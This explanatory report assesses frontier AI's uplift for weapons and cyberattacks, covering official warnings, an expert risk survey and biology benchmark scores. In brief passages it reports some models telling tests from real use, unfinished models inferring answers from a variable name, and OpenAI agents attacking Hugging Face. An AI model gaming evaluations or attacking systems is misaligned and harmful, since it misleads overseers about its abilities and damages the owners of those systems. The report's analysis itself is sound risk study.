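# Frontier AI, novel weapon design and offensive cyber operations: the warnings and the evidence

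## Novel weapons, advanced cyberattacks and the terms used to discuss them

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Since at least 2023, governments, scientists and the companies that build these models have warned that they could help people make weapons or attack computer systems in ways that were previously out of reach. Although people usually discuss the two dangers together, they involve different skills and different attackers. Researchers can also study cyberattacks far more directly, because the law allows them to run a model against a practice network with permission, but not to build a biological weapon to find out whether a model helps.

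The UK Government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper for that November's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, is an early official statement of the concern, though the government said it did not represent government policy. The paper said that existing systems had only a limited effect on biological and chemical security, and that experts disagreed about how large the danger would become. It also said it was unclear whether models gave people anything they couldn't already find through a web search, because studies had not yet compared the two. It gave a stronger warning about cyberattacks, saying that frontier AI was likely to make existing risks significantly worse, but left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

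### Models, agents and skills with two uses

Most frontier models are large language models. Developers first train them to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then train them further to follow instructions and solve problems. The term "frontier model" applies to newer models as the field advances. In 2023 it covered the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, and it now covers their successors.

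A chatbot answers a request with text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent is a model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Much of the difference comes from the surrounding software, which researchers call a scaffold. The scaffold prompts the model for a plan, gives it tools such as a web browser, and has it carry out the plan step by step. The same model can be a chatbot in one product and an agent in another, and a better scaffold can improve its results without any change to the model.

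In 2023, AI agents often got stuck in loops or failed at crucial steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, reported that agents could reliably finish some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Agents have since gone well beyond that.

The same knowledge of coding or biology can be used to help or to harm, so a developer cannot simply remove the harmful part from a model. A model that understands a program well enough to find a security flaw can help the program's maintainer fix it or help an intruder break in. A model that can work out why a laboratory procedure failed can help a student developing a medicine, but also someone who intends harm. Research of this kind is usually called "dual-use".

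Developers mostly respond with safeguards, meaning refusals, filters, monitoring and limits on access. These act on requests and users and largely leave the model's underlying skill in place, so an attacker can get through if they are too loose. Bengio and colleagues point out that overly strict safeguards also hamper the people defending networks. Safeguards are weakest on open-weight models, because anyone can download, run and modify these models and so remove the safeguards.

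### Four questions about weapons

In this debate "weapons" mostly means biological and chemical ones. Some writers use the word more broadly: 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse*, an overview from an organisation that gives career advice, includes entirely new technologies that nobody has yet built. That possibility is speculative, and it is hard to see how anyone would test for it. Even within biology and chemistry, the claim that AI "helps people make weapons" runs together four questions:

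- Can a model help a novice reproduce a weapon that already exists?
- Can it help an expert reproduce one faster?
- Can it help an expert create something new?
- Can it do the work itself, with little human help?

"Novel weapon design" means creating something new. In practice the discussion is about experts, since a beginner is poorly placed to develop an untried design. The developer Anthropic (2023), which has revised its safety policy many times, used almost the same phrase in a 2025 threshold about help to state weapons programmes, and reworded its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026. Novelty is separate from how much a model does on its own, because a model working with little help could in principle repeat known work or attempt something new.

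The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its brief *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that developers fully agreed only on the importance of measuring how much AI helps low-skilled people. Several firms also watched for help that would let highly trained people produce something new.

The distinction matters because help for novices increases the number of people who could cause a known kind of harm, while help with new designs could make the worst case more severe, even if very few people could use it. Evidence about one question also transfers badly to another, because a model could teach beginners well without producing original ideas, or produce original ideas that beginners could never carry out. According to Bengio and colleagues, it is still disputed whether models mainly strengthen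 people who already have expertise or mainly enable people who have none.

Turning a design into a weapon also takes much more work. AI-generated biological designs often fail to work as intended, so someone has to test them in a wet lab, a laboratory for physical rather than computer-based work. The Frontier Model Forum likewise cautioned that information alone may not overcome practical obstacles such as access to a laboratory and to dangerous materials. Biological design tools, specialised models that propose or predict biological structures, may also do much of the designing. A frontier model may then contribute by helping someone use a tool they could not have operated before.

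### Three questions about cyberattacks

Security specialists describe a cyberattack as a chain of stages. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) lists seven: reconnaissance, weaponisation, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and action on objectives. The attacker learns about a target, prepares, gets in, keeps control, and then carries out the goal of the attack, such as stealing data or destroying systems.

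The narrowest question is whether a model helps a human attacker with one of these stages. The attacker still plans the operation and decides what happens next, while the model saves time or makes up for skills the attacker lacks.

Finding zero-days is a more demanding test of a model. A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no fix exists when an attacker first uses it. An attacker who finds one still needs an exploit, a working means of using the flaw to gain access or control, and the target's other defences may still stop the attack. Defenders also want the ability to find unknown flaws more than any other, since a maintainer who finds a flaw first can fix it.

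An agent that is skilled at each stage of an operation may still be unable to run the whole operation unaided, from the first look at a target to the final objective. Suppose an operation has seven stages and the agent gets one try at each. If it succeeds at each stage 90% of the time, it completes all seven in 48% of attempts. At 80% per stage the figure falls to 21%, and at 99% it rises to 93%. This is only an illustration, because real agents can try again and real defenders interfere, but it suggests how results on whole operations could stay poor for a long time and then improve quickly.

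Developers already plan around three cyber capabilities. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, described a consensus on two danger points: significant help to people with limited expertise, and attacks that run from start to finish without human intervention. Nearly every member company also treated the discovery of zero-days as a major marker. Fully autonomous attacks are singled out because an AI system could work continuously against many targets at once, without the limits of a human attacker's skill and time.

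The Frontier Model Forum also acknowledged that companies' frameworks generally do not discuss how highly skilled, well-resourced groups might use these models, although such groups may be capable of the greatest harm. The companies also have not settled how to weigh a little help to thousands of novices against a lot of help to one capable attacker.

### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have, such as the internet. For example, if 10% of people can repair a bicycle gear with the internet and 15% can with a model, the ratio is 1.5 and the difference is 5 percentage points. A newspaper could accurately report that the model made people 50% more likely to succeed, that it helped five more people in every hundred, or that 85% of people failed even with its help, and these reports would leave very different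 impressions.

The ratio can also hide how rare success is. Suppose the repair requires a special part that only one person in a hundred can get, with or without the model. Overall success then goes from 0.1% to 0.15%. The ratio is still 1.5, but the difference has shrunk to 0.05 percentage points. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues for stating added risk in absolute terms, noting that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. That seems right, though a small absolute change can still matter a great deal if a single success would kill many people.

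Marginal risk is the risk with a model minus the risk without it. A rough way to estimate risk is to multiply the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm that a success causes. An uplift figure mainly concerns the chance of success. It does not show whether a model would lead more people to try or make a successful attempt more harmful.

The result then depends on what "without it" means, and researchers choose different baselines. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a world in which attackers make no significant use of AI. Some developers compare a model with the online resources of a fixed earlier year, others with whatever is publicly available now. In the bicycle example, suppose a free model already gets 14% of people to the finish. A new model that gets 15% there adds five points over the internet but only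 one point over the free model.

The argument for the second comparison is that withholding a model achieves little if people can get the same help elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts this reasoning for open-weight releases, stating that a model adds minimal risk if it only offers capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. It also notes that most evaluations still do not make the comparison systematically.

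A serious objection to comparing each new model only with existing tools is that small increases in risk add up. If five models in a row each raise the success rate by one percentage point, it goes from 10% to 15%, though no single release looks important. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects judging each open-weight release against the one before it for much the same reason. Using a fixed baseline year avoids the problem, though the Frontier Model Forum worries that it may become too inflexible as the world changes. Comparison with today's tools helps decide whether to release a particular model, while comparison with a fixed past year helps decide how much protection society now needs.

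The choice has practical effects because developers use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Many of these thresholds refer to "significant" or "meaningful" uplift, but neither word has an agreed numerical definition, so a developer could count the bicycle result as meeting such a threshold or as falling short of it.

### From ability to harm

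A model's ability in a test, the help it gives a real person and the harm that follows in the world are separate steps. Exams, hacking tasks and trials on a cyber range (a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks and defence) measure what a model can do. Trials with people measure uplift, which is how much a model helps them. Flaws that models find in real software show ability outside a test, and incident records come closest to measuring harm. Experts judging risks and developers making their own risk decisions draw on all this evidence and have to fill the gaps between the different kinds.

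A model can do well in a test and still be of little help, because the user may not know what to ask or which answers to trust. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which a model's accuracy on its own did not reliably predict how well people performed with it. They also describe an experiment, now old for this field, in which experienced programmers believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them by 19% on complex tasks. Users' reports of how much a model helped them are therefore weak evidence.

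Tests can also underestimate the risk. A person may easily get past an obstacle that stops a model when it works alone, and outsiders with better scaffolds have sometimes got better results from a model than its developer did in testing. Some models can also distinguish a test from real use, which makes a reassuring result harder to trust.

Someone who gets help from an AI model still needs intent, materials and physical skill to cause harm, and risks getting caught. An absence of recorded incidents could mean that models give little help, that safeguards work, that few people have tried, or that nobody has noticed. A rise in recorded cyberattacks is also ambiguous, because better detection would increase the count even if attackers had changed nothing. Guo and colleagues found that reports of real attacks often describe the final damage and leave out the stages that led to it. This can make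 it hard to tell what AI contributed.

Tests can match real attacks more closely for cyberattacks than for biological and chemical weapons. A flaw that a model finds in widely used software is the same flaw an attacker would use, and a cyber range can resemble a real company's network fairly closely. For biological and chemical weapons, law and treaties restrict what researchers may test and publish, so they often substitute harmless tasks that require similar skills and then have to argue that the results apply to weapons. Governments often classify the relevant data, especially on other states' use of AI, so the public evidence may omit some of the most important cases.

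## What experts and governments have warned of

Official warnings about AI and cyberattacks became much more urgent during 2026. In February an international scientific review still called it uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more. By December the UK's cyber agency had told organisations that any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. Warnings about biological weapons changed less, and the people who made them were fairly open that the evidence was mixed.

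### The scientific review of February 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, reviewed research published before December 2025. On biological weapons, much of the concern came from the developers' own testing. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. That is a weaker finding than a test showing that the models do help. Trials with people gave mixed results. A recent one found that models helped substantially with harmless substitute tasks, while earlier ones, which used small samples and older models, found little or no help.

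The evidence on cyberattacks was firmer. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers were already using AI in their operations, and in one competition an agent found 77% of the flaws in real software. But Bengio and colleagues judged that models could not yet run long attacks reliably without human help. They also said attackers might benefit first because they can simply try a tool to see if it works, while a power company needs some assurance before relying on an AI security tool, and the industry has no standard way to provide it.

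The International AI Safety Report described policymakers as facing an "evidence dilemma": acting early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed. Most of the warnings that followed were calls to act before firm evidence was available.

### Cyber warnings from April to December

On 16 April the UK government wrote to business leaders about models that could find weak defences at unprecedented speed. The government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, had already found a substantial increase in capability in models such as Anthropic's Mythos, Wired-Gov reported in *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026).

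The best-known warning came on 22 June 2026 from the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. In *The AI shift in cyber risk*, they predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They also said that AI was lowering barriers for attackers and shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack.

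The agencies gave no figures, cases or test results to support their statement. CyberScoop, in *Intel agencies*, noted that the agencies did not cite classified sources either, and that their reasoning matched what experts outside government had been saying for months. The agencies may well know more than they published, but readers cannot tell, so the statement is best treated as the judgement of six senior officials. The agencies advised taking systems off the internet where possible, installing security updates faster, replacing unsupported equipment, tightening access and rehearsing for a breach, and acknowledged that none of this was new.

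On 27 August, OpenAI published an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, about a "limited window" to strengthen defences. More than 100 organisations signed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, banks, insurers and security vendors, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026). The signatories predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months, but gave no numbers. They argued that defenders could already use AI to clear a backlog of old weaknesses, and should do so before attackers everywhere had equally capable models. TechInformed noted that the letter was voluntary and set no deadlines, binding requirements or funding amounts.

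Financial regulators also issued warnings in September, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. One came from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. Another came from the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, who also chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

Richard Horne, chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the Five Eyes agencies, warned the country in November of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports his explanation that AI had not created new ways to attack but had made it possible to find and use long-neglected weaknesses on a far larger scale. The summary of the AI chapter in the agency's annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (NCSC, 2026), similarly describes AI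 as unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. The NCSC is therefore predicting many more ordinary attacks rather than attacks that nobody could have carried out before.

NCSC officials differed in emphasis on whether attackers or defenders would come out ahead. In September Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the agency, argued that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers, so attacks would probably grow while automated defence caught up (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The November review said that defenders would keep the "structural advantage" because they own the network, can monitor and change it, and decide what counts as acceptable behaviour there. It added that they would have to invest to realise this advantage. The two views are compatible if Chismon was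 describing the next year or two and the review a longer period.

The NCSC issued its strongest warning on 1 December, in a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, after two OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardest simulated company network. Of all the cyber warnings, this one has the clearest public evidence behind it. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that fall short of basic security standards. It also said that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, and that such attacks would probably be detectable. It wanted organisations to update internet-facing systems within hours instead of days.

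### The letter about DNA orders

*In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter of 4 June, asked the US Congress to make companies that sell synthetic DNA, or machines for making it, check orders for dangerous sequences, verify their customers, and keep records so that investigators could trace a threat later. Press coverage described the letter as a warning about AI-derived bioweapons, but the title describes its contents better. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a co-organiser, published the text.

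The letter's signatories include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. Many biologists, former security officials and executives of DNA companies also signed, as did Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*. The letter says that the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI, so someone who doubts the larger claims made for AI could sign it without contradiction.

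The signatories gave one sentence of specific evidence about AI, which was that models now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields. They called the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed". They saw "a real possibility" that the lack of knowledge that has held back would-be attackers would become a much smaller obstacle. They gave no date or probability for this prediction, so it would be hard to show that it was wrong.

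This concern is mainly that more people could make known weapons. An earlier letter, from February, was more closely related to new designs. In it, researchers at leading institutions warned that AI systems could help people create dangerous viruses, or make existing ones worse, if anyone could obtain certain kinds of biological data, and they called for stronger safeguards on that data (Euronews, 2026). The February letter therefore seeks to control what specialised models can learn, while the later one seeks to control what people can buy.

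In private, AI leaders apparently worry about biology more than anything else. Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* that almost all of those it asked named a deadly pathogen as their biggest fear, and added that this was unlikely. People may fear an outcome most because it would be so severe, even if they think it improbable, so these answers are weak evidence of how likely it is.

### A survey that gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe

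Between September and November 2025, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 specialists from 37 countries for the odds of risks from AI (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Of the 272 specialists, 214 completed all three rounds.

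The survey covered 24 risks, including discrimination, loss of privacy, weapons, unemployment and environmental harm. For each risk they rated, respondents spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming that nobody would adopt further measures against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and companies would take practical, cost-effective steps.

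"Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. On the first assumption, the average probability of catastrophe was highest for "dangerous capabilities", at 21.5%, followed by "weapons and cyberattacks", at 21.0%. With practical measures in place, both fell to 12%.

Axios, in *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*, introduced the result in July as a one-in-five chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or cause "mass harm that could kill millions". This summary of the 21.5% is misleading. "Dangerous capabilities" covers weapons and hacking, but also deception, persuasion, political strategy, AI development and a system's ability to spread copies of itself. The harm could come from criminals, from a system with the wrong goals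 or from a malfunction. A large enough financial loss would also qualify, even if nobody died.

The two thresholds for catastrophe, $100 billion in damage and a million deaths, are far apart in severity. Treating them as equivalent values each life at $100,000, while US government agencies use figures of several million dollars. Saeri and colleagues acknowledged that the thresholds might not be equivalent. They had raised the financial one from $10 billion because some of the risks already cause more than that in damage every year. A respondent who added up losses over five years could therefore have reached $100 billion by imagining the damage from today's worst categories doubling, which is much easier to picture than a million deaths, particularly for cyberattacks.

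The "weapons and cyberattacks" category is also broad. It covers both criminals using off-the-shelf chatbots and states building autonomous weapons, and it includes explosives and nuclear weapons as well as biological and chemical ones. The combined figure therefore does not give the probability of an AI-assisted biological attack. Adding 21.5% and 21.0% would count some cases twice, because the categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues said that an AI system helping to make a bioweapon would plausibly belong in both.

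The estimates for individual risks also can't simply be combined into an overall probability of catastrophe, which the survey did not ask for. Respondents gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those 18 were independent and each stood at exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. They are not independent, because one disaster could count under several headings.

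The survey team invited specialists from its own database and asked them to nominate colleagues. It could track 826 of these invitations, and 163 people, or 20%, completed the survey. The rest of the panel volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. Respondents also chose which risks they knew enough about to rate, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. Someone who has spent years studying AI weapons probably finds them more worrying than the average AI researcher does, perhaps because they know more or because people who were already worried chose the field.

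Specialists in a subject are not necessarily good forecasters either. Saeri and colleagues cited research in which specialists often gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Earlier forecasting tournaments put the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01% to 0.35%, though they used a much stricter definition, with a threshold of around 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues also described their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which is a wide margin, since 2.15% is an order of magnitude below 21.5%.

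The published range around the 21.5% average, from 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how much the average might have moved with a different sample of similar respondents. It doesn't measure whether their estimates are accurate. The average also doesn't show how much respondents disagreed. It would be 20% if everyone answered 20%, but also if one respondent in five were certain of catastrophe and the others ruled it out. Saeri and colleagues did find that respondents differed sharply over how much probability to give to the worst outcomes.

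The survey shows that many people who work on AI risk put weapons and cyberattacks near the top of their concerns. In a separate question, every respondent saw all 24 risks and picked three. "Weapons and cyberattacks" was the most common choice, though only 26.8% picked it. The answers date from late 2025, so they can't reflect anything models did in 2026.

### A paper on the first AI-enabled terrorist attack

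A pre-mortem is a planning exercise in which people suppose that something has gone wrong and ask what led to it. Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock and Antonia Juelich applied the idea to terrorism in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 15 October 2026. They note that developers and government institutes now treat a major cyber, biological or chemical attack using AI as a credible concern, and ask which mistakes by developers, companies that distribute models, and governments could contribute to one.

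The approach is useful because it turns a general fear into claims about particular decisions. Casper and colleagues finish with nine predictions that they describe as falsifiable. The predictions concern how the first major attack may occur, so they can be tested only against that attack, unlike a forecast of more attacks by a given year. They also provide no evidence that an attack will happen, because their accuracy about how it would occur doesn't depend on how likely it is.

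### How the warnings compare with events so far

The first judgement to go out of date was a reassuring one by Bengio and colleagues, who said in February that models could not reliably run long attacks unaided. From April, models began to complete whole simulated attacks on AISI's practice networks, and by December they had beaten the hardest network. The mistake is understandable, since the document's evidence ended in December 2025, but it shows that even a large and careful group's statement about what models cannot do may hold for only a few months.

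Predictions of many more attacks have not come true so far. Martin reported that by late September software makers had issued security fixes at record rates since the Five Eyes statement, but cyberattacks had not risen comparably. In early November, Martin reported that experts had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws vendors were finding. So the Five Eyes agencies look right about how fast capabilities would change, but the wave of attacks that the signatories of the August letter expected within months has not come yet.

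Attacks may have stayed flat because the most capable models are still mostly controlled by companies that monitor their use. Open-weight models trail them by four to six months according to AISI reporting that the NCSC relied on, or by six to eight according to CyberScoop. If so, attacks should start to rise during 2027, as open-weight models catch up with the ones that beat the practice network. If attacks stay flat well after that, the warnings about volume will look much weaker.

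The NCSC has made the forecasts that are easiest to check, some of them in an earlier assessment of the period to 2027. Most warnings from other bodies are not tied to a date.

| Forecast | Due | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| More states and other groups gain AI tools for breaking into networks (NCSC) | 2027 | Investigations that identify new groups using such tools |
| Open-weight models reach hacking ability similar to the best models of late 2026 (KBY Technologies, on the NCSC's post) | During 2027 | The same simulated attack, run with an open-weight model |
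| AI-powered malware features in a ransomware attack on UK critical infrastructure (Martin, on the NCSC's review) | 2028 | One well-documented case |
| China and Russia routinely use AI in cyber operations (Martin, on the NCSC's review) | 2028 | Intelligence that may stay secret, and an agreed meaning of "routinely" |

The second forecast is the most useful of these because researchers can test it without waiting for a real attack. They cannot test the public warnings about biological weapons this way, because those warnings are vaguer and the decisive experiment would be illegal.

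### Headlines, interests and independent voices

The security specialist Bruce Schneier thought the Five Eyes statement was more measured than the "breathless headlines" about it. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) is an example. The agencies had written that adversaries were already using AI, and their "months" referred to a transformation in what both sides could do. Schneier's own essay, *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, also overstates the warning. It says the agencies warned in particular that models could hack into systems autonomously, which the statement does not mention.

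Schneier still saw a danger, arguing that computers have separated skill from ability. Hackers once had to understand the systems they attacked. Ready-made tools then let people without that understanding do damage, and AI is now extending this ability to many more people. He thinks the loss of training matters as well as the loss of difficulty, because doctors and engineers also learn ethical norms during their years of training, and someone who relies on a model for the same ability skips that training.

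This account is persuasive for hacking, where the tool can do the whole job, but less so for biological weapons, where someone must still do the laboratory work after getting a model's advice. Schneier also claimed that smaller open models, especially groups of them working together, were already as good as the leading companies' models. The December simulation counts against this, because one OpenAI model failed every attempt even though it had been released only months before the two models that succeeded. A lag of a few months can therefore still matter a great deal.

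A more pointed objection is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell both the models they warn about and the proposed remedy. The August letter calls on organisations to use AI for defence, apply "frontier capabilities" to the hardest problems and expand the programmes that give defenders access to powerful models. Security vendors and insurers also signed, and demand for their products tends to rise with fear of attacks. A warning can also serve as an advertisement, since capabilities that should alarm a hospital should also interest customers looking for a very capable model. According to Pinsent Masons, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it said that the model could find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

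The August signatories wanted AI developers to provide access, funding, testing and help for defenders, but did not propose that any developer delay or withhold a model. Their letter came out a day after OpenAI's technical report on an incident in which its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the June letter, AI executives asked for legal duties on companies that sell DNA, but not on companies that build AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described them as seeking safeguards against a threat that their own technology had helped create. DNA companies also signed the letter, but many of the largest already screen their orders, so a legal requirement would mostly burden competitors that don't.

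None of this makes the warnings false. Screening DNA orders could be a good idea whoever benefits from it, and companies that call their products dangerous also invite regulation and lawsuits. The usual reply to the objection is that people with nothing to sell say similar things. The Five Eyes agencies, financial regulators and the February review all expressed serious concern. In September, Martin noted similar worries from the Chinese Communist Party's top intelligence official, who has no reason to promote American software.

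The reply is right, but the people and agencies giving these warnings are less independent of each other, and of the companies, than their number suggests. When Bengio and colleagues described attackers' growing use of AI, they relied largely on reports from AI developers. Casper, an author of the Belfer paper, also helped write the February review and is a listed author of the MIT and Queensland survey. Public agencies also have their own interests. The NCSC's November warning accompanied plans to spend £130 million on a new vulnerability centre and a national network of defensive AI agents.

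Evidence from someone other than the seller is therefore worth more than another signature. Such evidence exists for cyberattacks. AISI built its own practice networks and ran the models against them, and after seeing the results, the NCSC urged organisations to reassess their risk and act faster. Anyone who distrusts OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra can look at AISI's results instead. For biological weapons, the June signatories had a comparison of how well models and virologists answered questions.

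## Tests of what models know about biology and chemistry

The comparison behind the June letter probably came from the Virology Capabilities Test, in which models and virologists answer the same hard questions about laboratory work. Developers and governments use many tests of this kind. Specialists write the questions and check one another's work, a second group answers the questions to set a human baseline, and researchers score models against it. The method is cheap and easy to repeat, and nobody has to handle dangerous material.

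### How the Virology Capabilities Test works

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, created the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers that model's abilities and safeguards, describes 322 questions written and reviewed by virologists. Each question presents a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements about it. A model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right about once in 16 tries, and a ten-statement question about once in a thousand.

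SecureBio had 36 virologists take the test, and their average score was 22.1%. The strict marking explains much of this low score. On a question with six statements, someone who judges each statement correctly 78% of the time gets the whole question right only about 22% of the time. By the same rough arithmetic, a model that scores 61%, nearly three times the experts' average, judges about 92% of statements correctly, so it makes a bit over a third as many mistakes on individual statements as the experts do.

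In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialties, which would mean that it beat all but two of the 36. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026) repeats this result from the International AI Safety Report. The result is still widely quoted, but newer models do much better than the virologists' average. GPT-6 Astra reached about 58% in September 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra at about 61%, beside Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at the top of the chart.

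A model might score well by using clues in the wording instead of knowledge of virology. SecureBio therefore wrote a second version of the test that is harder to answer through shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra again scored about 61%, which is good evidence that clues do not explain the result. The concern is still reasonable, because in a different OpenAI test, some unfinished versions of a model inferred the number of correct answers from a variable name in the testing software. This contributed to OpenAI's decision to retire that test.

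### How refusals change the scores

Developers train models to refuse some dangerous questions, and giving a refusal zero makes it look the same as ignorance. On the virology test, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8% with refusals marked wrong and 63.1% with refusals marked right. SecureBio excluded refused questions and got 57.8%. The highest figure is the most cautious one for judging danger, because it assumes that the model would have answered every refused question correctly.

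How refusals are scored can determine whether a model reaches a warning level. OpenAI has a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about know-how that people usually pick up from colleagues or from their own failed experiments. GPT-6 Astra's results on it are equivalent to 38 right answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. OpenAI's warning level is 80%, and the model scores 63% if refusals count as wrong and 90% if they count as right.

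Leaving out refused questions also makes scores unreliable if there are many of them. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some of its biology tests. A model that refuses 90% of the questions is scored only on the other 10%, which are probably the ones that looked least dangerous.

### A test on which models still trail experts

ProtocolQA tests whether models can find and fix mistakes in protocols, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. FutureHouse wrote the original multiple-choice questions, and OpenAI rewrote 108 of them to require short written answers. Each question presents a commonly used published protocol with a glaring error added, describes the result and asks how to fix the procedure. OpenAI gave the test to 19 scientists with doctorates and at least a year of laboratory experience, and set its warning level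 at 54%, the score of a strong expert.

Earlier in 2026 OpenAI reported 43.8% for GPT-5.3 Codex. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 41.4%, or 45.4% with refusals counted as correct, so it did not outscore the experts either. The drop amounts to fewer than three questions and probably means nothing. The lack of progress is more surprising, because GPT-6 Astra is a much more capable model.

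| OpenAI's test | Questions | Expert level used as a warning | GPT-6 Astra | With refusals marked right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Know-how, multiple choice | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

GPT-6 Astra beat the experts on TroubleshootingBench, which also requires written answers, so the need to write an answer can't be the whole explanation. TroubleshootingBench ought to be the harder test, because its questions come from 52 protocols that scientists had used themselves and that aren't available online. Perhaps some ProtocolQA questions have several sensible fixes and the marking accepts only one. That would lower every model's score, but it wouldn't explain why the scientists did better.

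A model's result on one biology test is also a poor guide to its result on another. GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI's specialised biology model, matched or beat the general GPT-5.5 on every listed test except the one on virology. OpenAI had not specifically trained it in that subject.

The expert levels in the table are calculated in different ways. For three of the tests, OpenAI used roughly the 80th percentile, a score that about one expert in five beats. TroubleshootingBench had only 12 experts, so its level depends on the scores of two or three people. For the know-how test, OpenAI used the most common expert answer to each question. A group's most common answer is usually better than a typical member's, so that test's 80% level is a demanding standard.

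### What the UK government's tests found

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers models released up to that October. AISI has two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one for biology and one for chemistry. Experts scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. Models first beat the biology experts in early 2024, and by 2025 the best models scored 60% higher than the experts, which works out to about 61%. Models were further behind in chemistry but catching up quickly.

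On questions about experiments that had gone wrong, the biology experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher, which works out to roughly 83%. By then every frontier model that AISI tested could beat the experts on these questions.

AISI's experts are easier to outperform than SecureBio's. AISI's panel consisted of people with doctorates "or equivalent professionals", and its example of an equivalent is someone with at least four years in biosecurity policy, who may never have had to troubleshoot a failed experiment. SecureBio compared models with virologists answering questions in their own fields, so its result is more impressive even though the percentages are lower.

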